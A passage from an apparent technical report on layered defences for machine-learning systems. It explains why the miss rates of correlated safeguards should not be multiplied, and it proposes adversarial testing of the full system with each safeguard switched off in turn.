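If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten does. An enemy will look for attacks that all three miss, so multiplying their miss rates almost always underestimates the share of attacks that get through.

The image experiments with Su and colleagues' stack, CoTTA and SAFER support this caution. Combining defences clearly helped against attacks that weren't designed for the combination, but it is much less certain to help against attackers who know about the combination. None of these experiments tested a filter, a parameter bound, an alarm and a rollback together, as a military system might use them.

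Testers can best measure this in the simulated missions. They would first search for the most damaging attack on the complete system, with full knowledge of every layer. They would then repeat the search with each safeguard switched off in turn. For eight safeguards, they would test nine versions of the system instead of all 256 possible combinations. If removing a safeguard does not change the worst damage, that safeguard may be adding only delay and false alarms. If removing it makes the system safer, as it would with the outdated filter above, the designers have found a fault that testing the parts separately could not have revealed.
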